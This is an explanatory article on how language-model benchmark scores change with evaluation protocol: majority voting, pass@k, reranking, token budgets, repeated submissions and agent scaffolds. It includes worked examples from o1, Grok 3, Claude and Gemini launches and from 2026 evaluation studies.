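Imagine a test of three questions with four options each. The model picks the correct answer to the first with probability 0.9. On the second, the probability is only 0.4, but the wrong options get 0.2 each, so the correct answer is still the likeliest. On the third, the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. The formulas give the following results (where it matters, the remaining probability is split evenly among the other options, and ties are settled at random):

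| Question | Pass@1 | Vote of 5 | Endless vote | Pass@5 | All 5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 99.6% | 100% | >99.9% | 59% |
| Second | 40% | 51% | 100% | 92% | 1% |
| Third | 30% | 22% | 0% | 83% | 0.2% |
| Score | 53% | 58% | 67% | 92% | 20% |

The same model scores between 20% and 92% on the same questions, depending on the protocol. Majority voting raises the score on the second question but lowers it on the third, where the model's most common answer is wrong and each extra sample makes that answer more likely to win. As the number of votes grows, the score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct, which here is two out of three.

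Voting many times also makes a system consistent. A model that is sometimes right on a question becomes nearly always right or nearly always wrong on it. Here, the system would get the first two questions right and the third wrong on almost every run, so its pass@1, pass@5 and all-5-correct scores would all be close to 67%.

The 92% in the table is less impressive when compared with blind guessing. Someone who guesses blindly among four options has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, and a pass@16 of 99%. On multiple-choice tests, pass@k is therefore a very poor measure of knowledge when k is large. Majority voting does not raise the score for blind guessing, which stays at 25%.

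### Models with the same pass@1 can differ on everything else

Pass@1 is an average that doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model with an even chance on every task. With 20 attempts per task, the first model still solves 50% of the tasks at least once (pass@20) and 50% in all 20 attempts. The second solves nearly 100% at least once and nearly none in all 20 attempts.

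Real models fall between having the same chance of success on every task and always solving the same tasks. In the original τ-bench tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so a good part of its success came from tasks it could do reliably.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 led with a pass@1 of 66.5% and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. Kimi-K3, an open model, was nine points behind on pass@1, at 57.4%. It solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% all 20 times. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth among the off-the-shelf models on pass@1 but second on the share of tasks solved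 all 20 times. A company choosing an agent to run unattended would care more about that second measure, while one that can check every result and retry might prefer Kimi-K3 to models with a higher pass@1.

The effect of majority voting also depends on how the model's success rates are spread across questions. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs five cases with two possible answers, all with a single-attempt accuracy of 75%. As the number of votes increases, the score can stay flat, rise, fall, or change direction. If the model has a 75% chance on every question, its score approaches 100% as votes are added. If it always solves three quarters of the questions and always fails the rest, voting leaves the score at 75%. If it always solves 51% of the questions and has a 49% chance on each of the others, its single-attempt accuracy is still 75%, but its score falls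 towards 51% as votes are added.

*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) finds that adding votes raises the score on easy questions and lowers it on hard ones. The total score can therefore change direction as votes are added only if a benchmark contains both kinds. If the score on the easy questions levels off first, the total rises and then declines.

Voting can therefore also change which of two models is ahead. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, reports such a reversal on tests with two possible answers. The paper also proves that if each question is attempted twice, and exactly one attempt is correct more than twice as often as both are wrong, a vote of three will beat a single attempt on average. A developer with two stored runs of a yes-or-no test could check this without running the model again. With four options, the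 condition is still sufficient but stricter than necessary.

### Voting on GPQA Diamond

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from each of two small models. A majority vote over the 64 answers lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet overall scores rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

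Majority voting can lower accuracy slightly on many questions and still modestly improve the overall score if it raises accuracy a lot on a few others. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 10 percentage points. If it gets a question right 40% of the time and the correct answer is its most common one, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 60 points. Bahuguna also tried, unsuccessfully, to use the first few answers to predict which questions to vote on. Even when Llama's answers agreed most strongly, the most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

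These are weak models, and voting can change the scores of top-ranked models much less. If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most one half. A model with a pass@1 of 95% can therefore favour a wrong answer on no more than 10% of the questions, so a majority vote over unlimited attempts would score between 90% and 100%. That range is still wider than the gap of fewer than four questions between the leading models, so even for them, one model's majority-vote score can't safely be compared with another's single-attempt score.

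### The o1 table of September 2024

Majority votes became a familiar sight in launch announcements with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives two GPQA Diamond scores for each model, one at pass@1 and one by a vote of 64. The question counts below come from Bahuguna:

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o, pass@1 | GPT-4o, vote | o1-preview, pass@1 | o1-preview, vote | o1, pass@1 | o1, vote |
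|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 198 | 50.6 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6 | 63.2 | 65.9 | 73.7 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2 | 43.0 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| Physics | 86 | 59.5 | 68.6 | 89.4 | 89.5 | 92.8 | 94.2 |

On the top line, o1 leads o1-preview by four points at pass@1 but trails it by 0.3 points in the majority vote. This reversal is quite possible. It would mean that the correct answer was o1-preview's most common answer on slightly more questions, but that o1-preview gave it less reliably.

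However, the subject scores in the table contradict o1-preview's printed vote total of 78.3%. Weighting its three subject scores by the number of questions gives 74.2%. The same calculation reproduces all three models' pass@1 totals and GPT-4o's vote total, but it gives 78.3% for o1's vote instead of the printed 78.0%. The table probably contains a mistake, perhaps with o1's total in o1-preview's column. Going by the subject scores, o1 answered about 155 questions correctly by majority vote and o1-preview about 147, so o1 led on both pass@1 and majority vote.

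The small drop in biology does fit the formulas. On 19 questions, o1's pass@1 of 69.2% equals 13.15 questions and its vote score of 68.4% equals 13. The simplest explanation is that o1's most common answer was correct on 13 questions. Voting would have raised those to full marks and removed the partial credit o1 earned on the other six, for a net loss of 0.15 of a question. Voting also reversed the two models' order in biology, with o1-preview getting 14 questions right and o1 getting 13, but a difference of one question is far too small to support a conclusion.

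### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025 a chart that mixed the two kinds of score started a public argument. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was launching Grok 3 and compared it with other reasoning models on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians whose two papers have 15 questions each. The chart put Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini above o3-mini (high), the best model that OpenAI then offered. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the numbers:

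| Model | Pass@1 | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6 | not in the chart |

An OpenAI employee objected that xAI had compared its own models' majority-vote scores over 64 attempts with o3-mini's single-attempt (pass@1) score. When each model had one attempt, both Grok models scored lower than o3-mini. Tech Edition's *Did xAI mislead the public about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025) adds that Grok 3 also scored slightly lower than o1 at a medium setting, although xAI was marketing Grok 3 as the world's smartest AI.

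Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, answered that the company had reported its results accurately and had only done what OpenAI did. Both points have some merit. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) labels the 93.3% as cons@64, its "highest level of test-time compute", and OpenAI's o1 announcement had drawn its bars in the same style, with a solid part for pass@1 and a shaded part for the vote of 64.

The precedent is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI had mostly compared its own models with one another, as Tech Edition notes. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI had shown that o3-mini (high) with one attempt beat o1 (medium) even when o1 had 64 votes. Since the older model had the advantage, the new model's lead would have held up under equal treatment. xAI's chart instead showed its new model with the advantage, and the lead disappeared without it.

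An unnamed independent researcher then made a fuller chart using majority votes over 64 answers for nearly every model. That fixed the mismatch, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that nobody outside the companies knew how much computing each score had required. Even with 64 answers per model, a comparison is unequal if one model spends ten times as long reasoning before each answer.

xAI's Grok 3 mini scored higher than Grok 3 with one attempt but lower with majority voting. Each gap amounts to about one of the 30 questions, so chance could explain both. The gain from voting was much larger, at 16 points for Grok 3. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can be spread across many values and a correct answer can win with a modest share of the votes. GPQA questions have only four options, so wrong answers can't spread out in the same way.

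xAI's announcement has a GPQA score too, 84.6%, in the sentence after the one about AIME. The cons@64 label appears only in the first sentence, and a reader of the text has no way of knowing whether it applies to the second.

### When the product itself makes many attempts

Five days after xAI's announcement, Anthropic published a GPQA score of 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost the same as Grok 3's. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the company used the equivalent of 256 independent samples per question, each with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, and had a separate scoring model pick the answer. It plotted separate lines for this method, for the majority vote and for pass@N, and stated that parallel sampling wasn't available in the released model. A customer who asked the released model each question once should therefore have expected a lower score.

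Later in 2025 xAI began selling this kind of method as Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on the same problem in parallel and returns one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions, Scientific American reports 25.4% for Grok 4 on its own, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy. More than two thirds of the rise from 25.4% to 44.4% came with the addition of tools, so comparing only the first and last scores would greatly overstate the benefit of parallel agents.

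The score of such a product counts as a pass@1, because the user asks once and gets one answer, and nothing inside the product has access to the answer key. Google DeepMind uses the label this way for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it replies. The product may still have chosen its answer from many attempts, by a vote or some other method. If someone sold the model from the three-question example with a large enough vote built in, the product's pass@1 would be close to 67%, while the pass@1 of the model alone would remain 53%, and both scores would be correctly labelled.

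The outside view makes sense for a buyer, who gets the whole product and pays for all of it. It works less well for comparing models. Comparing Deep Think's pass@1 with that of a model that follows a single line of reasoning has the same flaw as xAI's chart, except that the label no longer shows it. Outsiders usually can't count the hidden attempts and can see only the price and the waiting time. The all-k-correct score offers a partial clue, since a system that votes internally should give the same answer on nearly every run, but so would a model that strongly favors one answer without voting.

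## Reranking, repeated submissions and larger thinking budgets

A majority vote picks the most common answer. Reranking instead uses a scoring model or a set of tests to choose the best answer to submit. Developers can also let a model think longer before it answers, or let it submit several answers to the same task. Each method uses more inference compute and can raise a score by more than the gap between rival models.

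### How reranking works

On a GPQA question, the model answers N times, writing out its reasoning each time. A scorer then rates how good each answer looks without seeing the answer key, and the system submits only the highest-rated answer for grading. Anthropic mentions two kinds of scorer: a second copy of the model that checks the work, and a scoring function learned from data. For code, tests can do some of the scoring.

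Reranking can succeed only if at least one candidate is correct. Its chance of success on a question is therefore

P(at least one of N candidates is correct) × P(the scorer picks a correct one, if there is one).

The accuracy of reranking is the probability that at least one of N samples is correct (pass@N), multiplied by the probability that the scorer then selects a correct one. Pass@N is therefore the upper limit, and a system reaches it only if its scorer selects a correct answer whenever there is one. If the scorer picks at random, the result is no better than pass@1.

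In the three-question example, the model answered the third question correctly 30% of the time. A vote over five answers was right only 22% of the time, but at least one of the five was correct 83% of the time (pass@5). A scorer that finds the correct answer in 70% of those cases would raise the result to 58% because, unlike a vote, it can select an answer that the model rarely gives.

Adding candidates doesn't always help, because scorers make mistakes. Suppose that 2% of the model's answers to this question contain an error so convincing that the scorer rates them above any correct answer, and that the scorer is otherwise perfect. Reranking then selects a correct answer only if the candidates include at least one correct answer and no convincing error. The probability of this is 0.98ᴺ − 0.68ᴺ, which is 30% for one candidate, 76% for five and 80% for ten, but falls to 72% for 16 and below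 1% for 256, while pass@N keeps rising towards 100%.

### o1 at two olympiads

When OpenAI announced o1, it reported that the model averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem and 83% with a majority vote over 64 answers. The model scored 93% when a learned scoring function reranked 1,000 answers and picked one. The difference between the vote and reranking is about three of the 30 problems across the two exams. The correct answer to those problems was probably in the minority among the model's answers, although a vote over 1,000 answers might also have gotten one or two of the closer ones right.

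OpenAI's announcement opens by claiming that o1 places among the top 500 students in the United States on this exam. The claim is based on o1's reranked score of 13.9 out of 15. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 11.1.

OpenAI also entered a model derived from o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, under the same rules as the human contestants. It had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit 50 programs for each. The system generated many more programs than that and chose which to submit using the contest's public tests, tests the model wrote itself, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal. Selection therefore closed a little over a quarter of the gap between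 random choice and 10,000 submissions. The model could often write a better program than the ones submitted, but the system failed to identify it.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025

Anthropic reported a GPQA score of 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet using reranking with the equivalent of 256 samples per question. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* gives 78.2% for a single attempt with up to 64,000 thinking tokens, and 68.0% without extended thinking. Reranking therefore added 6.6 points, and extended thinking added about ten. Vals AI got slightly lower single-attempt scores in its own runs, 75.3% with thinking and 67.4% without. According to Anthropic, the reranked score kept improving with more samples after the majority-vote score had levelled off, so convincing wrong answers can't have been a serious problem for its scorer.

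The 84.8% score was expensive to produce. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens, including thinking, so an answer that used all 64,000 thinking tokens would cost just under a dollar. Generating 256 answers would cost up to $246 per question, or $49,000 for all 198 Diamond questions. The actual cost was probably well below that, because Claude usually stops thinking before it reaches its limit.

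On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported 63.7% with a single attempt and 70.3% with a high-compute method. For the high-compute result, the model wrote several patches for each issue, and the system discarded any that failed the visible regression tests, which are tests already in the repository that check whether existing functions still work. A learned scoring model then ranked the remaining patches, and the system submitted the top one without access to the hidden tests that decide the score. Regression tests can detect that a patch breaks something, but usually not that it fixes the reported bug, and a patch that changes nothing would pass nearly all of them. The system therefore relied mainly on the scoring model to identify patches that fixed the bug.

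Other companies built similar systems. Trae, which makes an AI coding tool, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini write patches for the same issue to get more varied patches. A "Tester" agent then looked up the relevant regression tests and removed the patches that failed them. The system's score can't be credited to any one of the three models.

News coverage soon blurred the distinction between Anthropic's two scores. The newsletter article *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* gives the 70.3% as an average over 16 trials and doesn't mention filtering or ranking. For AIME 2024, it puts Claude's 80.0% below o1's 83.3%. Claude's score came from parallel attempts and o1's from OpenAI's vote over 64 samples. With one attempt, Claude scored 61.3%, according to R&D World, and o1 scored 74.4%, which widens the gap from about three points to about 13.

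The 70.3% also made Claude look better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a new rival. Buntz (2025), in *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points*, lists SWE-bench Verified as a test on which Claude beat Gemini, by 70.3% to 63.8%. Google stated that it had achieved Gemini's results without costly techniques "like majority voting". If so, the fair comparison was between Claude's 63.7% and Gemini's 63.8%.

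### Separate rows for one attempt and several

Google later made the distinction explicit. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has two rows for SWE-bench Verified. "Single attempt" rules out majority voting and other parallel computing, while "multiple attempts" allows the system to select among candidate answers before it submits one. The table below gives both scores for six models, with the gain in percentage points:

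| Model | Single attempt | Multiple attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.3% | 34.2% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.4% | 34.2% | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 60.3% | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% | 67.2% | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 |

The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scores slightly higher with several attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro does with one. These rows also cast some doubt on the tie between Claude and Gemini, because the 63.8% Google announced in March falls between the two scores it later reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model and the agent software may both have changed in the meantime.

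A similar table for GPQA Diamond, in Google DeepMind's *Enhanced reasoning*, lists the 84.6% from xAI's Grok 3 launch announcement under multiple attempts and gives 80.2% for a single attempt. Claude Opus 4 rises from 79.6% with a single attempt to 83.3% with multiple attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 86.4% with a single attempt, higher than either model's multiple-attempt score. On AIME 2025, the extra attempts add far more, about 15 points for Claude Opus 4.

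Separate rows for single and multiple attempts are a clear improvement on one row, but "multiple attempts" can mean a vote among 64 attempts for one model and a reranked set of unknown size for another. Single-attempt scores are easier to compare in this respect, but Google warns that the SWE-bench Verified scores still aren't directly comparable because each company used its own scaffold and machines.

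### Longer thinking in a single attempt

Extra compute can also go into one long chain of reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics problems rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Each equal gain therefore takes more tokens than the last, and the gains have to stop as the score approaches 100%.

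Larger thinking budgets seem to have stopped raising the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3% at xhigh effort and 96.1% at max, a difference of less than half a question. In Vals AI's results, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 93.9% using an average of about 4,000 tokens per question, while Qwen 3.8 Max scored 93.7% using nearly 14,000. A reader comparing current GPQA scores can therefore mostly ignore the thinking budget, provided it isn't very small. This doesn't apply to agents, because they also spend tokens on reading files, running programs and correcting their own mistakes.

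### An experiment with budgets of millions of tokens

The most thorough test of these effects comes from a group based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models in one simple scaffold: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They used five benchmarks:

- SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer software tasks than SWE-bench Verified
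- Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for an agent working at a command line
- FrontierMath, which contains expert-level mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam, without its multiple-choice questions
- HealthBench Hard, a set of medical conversations that a model grades against physicians' criteria

McFadyen and colleagues ran each model on each task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without, for almost 24,000 runs. They also reused the institute's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

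Each run on the five main benchmarks had a budget of between 5 million and 30 million tokens. The budget includes everything the model reads, and an agent rereads much of its history at every step, so only part of the budget goes to new reasoning. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the scaffold ended the run if another model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent.

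To measure the effect of the budget, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the largest budget evaluators usually allow with the score at their own limit. The last column of this table, a rough rate, is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
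| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points. Terminal-Bench's gain was small mostly because its budget increased only slightly. Relative to that increase, its score rose almost as fast as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The usual budgets for both benchmarks also vary a lot. Some evaluators of SWE-Bench Pro stop the agent after 50 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate at under half a million tokens, and the 0.3-point gain doesn't measure how much such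 a tight limit lowers scores.

Another reason to doubt the FrontierMath figure is that the test included only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems per model. In the cybersecurity tests, most models were still improving at the largest budgets. This matters for risk assessments because a determined attacker may use a far larger budget than an evaluator.

Larger budgets also widened the gap between old and new models on some tests. As the budget grew on FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On most of the benchmarks, newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget from year to year could therefore underestimate progress.

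### Repeated submissions, with and without feedback

After each submission, the scaffold invited the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. In the runs without feedback, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the runs with feedback, it told the model whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and stopped once the model had fully succeeded. The table shows how much the score rose from the first submission to the last:

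| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 |

These gains, like pass@k scores, are upper limits because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submission in it was correct. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who read only the final answer would have seen less of the gain. A small pilot reranked the answers from a single run by having a model pick the best submission, and this recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

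On SWE-Bench Pro, however, models tended to keep a correct patch after finding it, so most of the 12.7 points should remain if only the last patch counts. Asking an agent to reconsider its work may raise its score by ten points or more, but doubling its token budget does almost nothing, because nearly all the benefit came within the first four submissions, long before the budget ran out. Two evaluators who gave the same model the same number of tokens could therefore get quite different scores if only one asked it to reconsider its work.

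Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where models could use each rejection to rule out an answer and kept finding new correct answers for a dozen submissions. McFadyen and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions, such as those in GPQA, because any model could score 100% by trying all four letters. They consider feedback realistic when users can check answers, for example by running code or verifying a formal proof, but less so for open-ended expert questions.

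Repeated submissions also give a faulty grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, a model that never finds the right answer has an 18% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. McFadyen and colleagues checked their grader for Humanity's Last Exam against two stronger models and found that it had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, ten tries would add at most half a percentage point to the score.

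### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long run or divide them among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full token budget with ten runs at a tenth of the budget each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On average, the ten short runs scored higher on every benchmark. Scores rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, where an answer counted as a success if it beat the median. The gain was 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench and only 2.8 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

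Splitting the budget across several runs helps only if each run still has enough tokens to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs overtook one long run only at a total of 23 to 30 million tokens, compared with about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. An exam question needs a good idea, and each new run is another chance to have one, but a software agent has to reread the same files every time it starts over.

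Newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored lower with ten short runs than with one long run, even though the comparison favours the short runs. A real system would have to choose one of the ten answers, and its scorer would sometimes pick a wrong one.

### Publishing a curve instead of a single score

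McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of compute and compare models at matched budgets. One set of long runs is enough to plot the full curve of score against tokens used. The evaluator gives every run a large budget and records how many tokens the model had used when it first got the task right. The score at a given number of tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by then.

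The shortcut could understate how well a model would do on a small budget, because an agent that knows it has 30 million tokens may work more slowly than one that knows it has 1 million. Epoch AI's scaffold, for example, tells the model how many tokens remain. A curve of first successes also can't fall, so it doesn't show when a model abandons a correct answer.

The cost depends mostly on the benchmark, and for GPQA Diamond it would be trivial. On SWE-bench Verified, a limit of 30 million tokens for each of the 500 tasks allows up to 15 billion tokens. A single pass could cost $30,000 at $2 per million tokens, the input price that Vals AI lists for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, before any discount for text the model rereads. Few runs would use the whole budget, since only about 8% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs without feedback did. Developers and government institutes can easily afford this. A university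 group could perhaps afford it for one or two models, but not for every new release.

Some leaderboards print the cost beside each score. On Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the SWE-Agent scaffold scored 72% for about $464. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* gives costs per task on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at $200 per task, and the released o3 scored 60.8% at $0.50. o3-pro scored 59.3% at $4.16, so there was no reason to pay for it over the released o3 on this test. The choice between the two versions of o3 depends on whether 15 points are worth 400 times the price, and ARC Prize concludes that there is no single winner.

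Plotting each model's score against its budget settles a comparison if one model is ahead at every budget. If the curves cross, the plot shows at which budget the order changes, which is more useful than two scores at unknown budgets. But the comparison can be unfair whether budgets are measured in tokens or money. A token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, and prices include profit margins and discounts. The Princeton leaderboard ignores any discount for reread text when it calculates SWE-Agent's costs. Its "high" reasoning setting is 4,096 tokens for models from companies other than OpenAI, so "high" may mean different amounts of thinking for different models.

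Each curve also applies to only one protocol. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so a developer could choose the more flattering curve as easily as it could choose a flattering score. Curves don't correct for differences in scaffold either. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified set-up in February 2026, it changed the scaffold, the environments and the token limits together. Scores rose significantly, but the results don't show how much of the rise came from the larger budget.

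Most publishers don't yet report all the settings behind even one score. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources of published results, including system cards, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 56% didn't state the number of independent runs per task, and 46% didn't state how many answers the model could submit.

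## Scaffolds and tools on SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, the same model can solve many more tasks in one scaffold than in another, but researchers disagree about how many. Some recent studies find gaps of a few percentage points, and one finds a gap of 44.

### What a scaffold does during a task

In the sympy task, for example, the model might output a command to search the repository for `kernS`, the function that crashes. The scaffold runs the search, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model retains no information between calls. Later steps therefore use more tokens than earlier ones, and Epoch AI notes that total token use grows quadratically with the number of calls.

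Epoch gives the model three ways to edit a file once it has found the fault: ordinary shell commands, a tool that replaces one exact passage of text with another, and a tool that applies a patch listing the lines to remove and add. Epoch chose the two editing tools because they follow the formats of Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces, which other developers often adopt.

Most scaffolds also let the model run its own tests before it finishes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which evaluated three models on a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, found that testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of solving the task. Testing may not be the cause, however. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of scaffolds' source code, cites an experiment in which adding or removing instructions to test changed scores by at most 2.6 points. Runs that are going well may be more likely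 to reach the testing stage.

When a conversation exceeds the model's context window, mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt, while Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode summarise the conversation and continue. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In mini-SWE-agent, 11 of the 45 attempts exceeded the window, compared with at most one in each of the other two scaffolds. Most of the 11 were on tasks that the model also failed in the other scaffolds, so the overflows had little effect on its score. How a scaffold handles long conversations matters more when the window is small. In an experiment by Lewis, described in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), changing only this part of a scaffold raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169.

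The scaffold also needs a rule for when to end a run. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent end it when the model explicitly submits its work, while Codex and OpenCode end it at the first reply that doesn't call a tool. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (Zarzycki, 2026) shows how the second rule can end a run too early. One task was a feature request phrased as a question. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b answered with advice on using the software, and Codex ended the run with the code unchanged.

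### Fixed pipelines, agents and commercial products

The scaffolds that evaluators have used on SWE-bench Verified range from programs that make nearly every decision themselves to programs that leave nearly everything to the model:

| Scaffold | What chooses the next step | What the model can use | When a run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | the program | no tools | after the last stage |
| SWE-agent | the model | special tools for inspecting and editing files, and a shell | when the model submits |
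| mini-SWE-agent | the model | a shell | when the model submits |
| Claude Code, Codex | the model | the product's own tools, and a shell | in Codex, at a reply without a tool call |

Agentless works in fixed stages: find the faulty code, write a repair, and test it. The model produces the output of each stage, but it can't run commands or choose to return to an earlier one. SWE-agent lets the model choose its own steps and gives it tools designed for models rather than people. mini-SWE-agent, from the same project, drops those tools and relies on the model's skill with the command line.

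Claude Code and Codex are products for working programmers, and their instructions are much longer than mini-SWE-agent's. Liu and Han report that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. A strong model may not need most of these instructions and tools. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its shell, or used a release from a year earlier, Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hard tasks changed by no more than one task.

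If a scaffold makes too many of the decisions, the score no longer measures the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a data-collection test in which the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When Zhang and colleagues left these decisions to the models and compared the submitted data with the correct records, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Agentless is a much milder case, because the model still has to find the bug and write the fix.

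### From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro

When OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it noted how much the scaffold can change a model's score. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, the same model, GPT-4, had scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that retrieved files for it to read and 28.3% with a later one, CodeR. OpenAI concluded that developers should repeat their risk evaluations even after training ends, since someone may build a better scaffold for an existing model. Agentless, a fixed pipeline, was still competitive at the time and produced GPT-4o's score of 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified at the benchmark's launch.

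Newer models have narrowed the gap between minimal and elaborate scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects these scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | none given | 76.2% |

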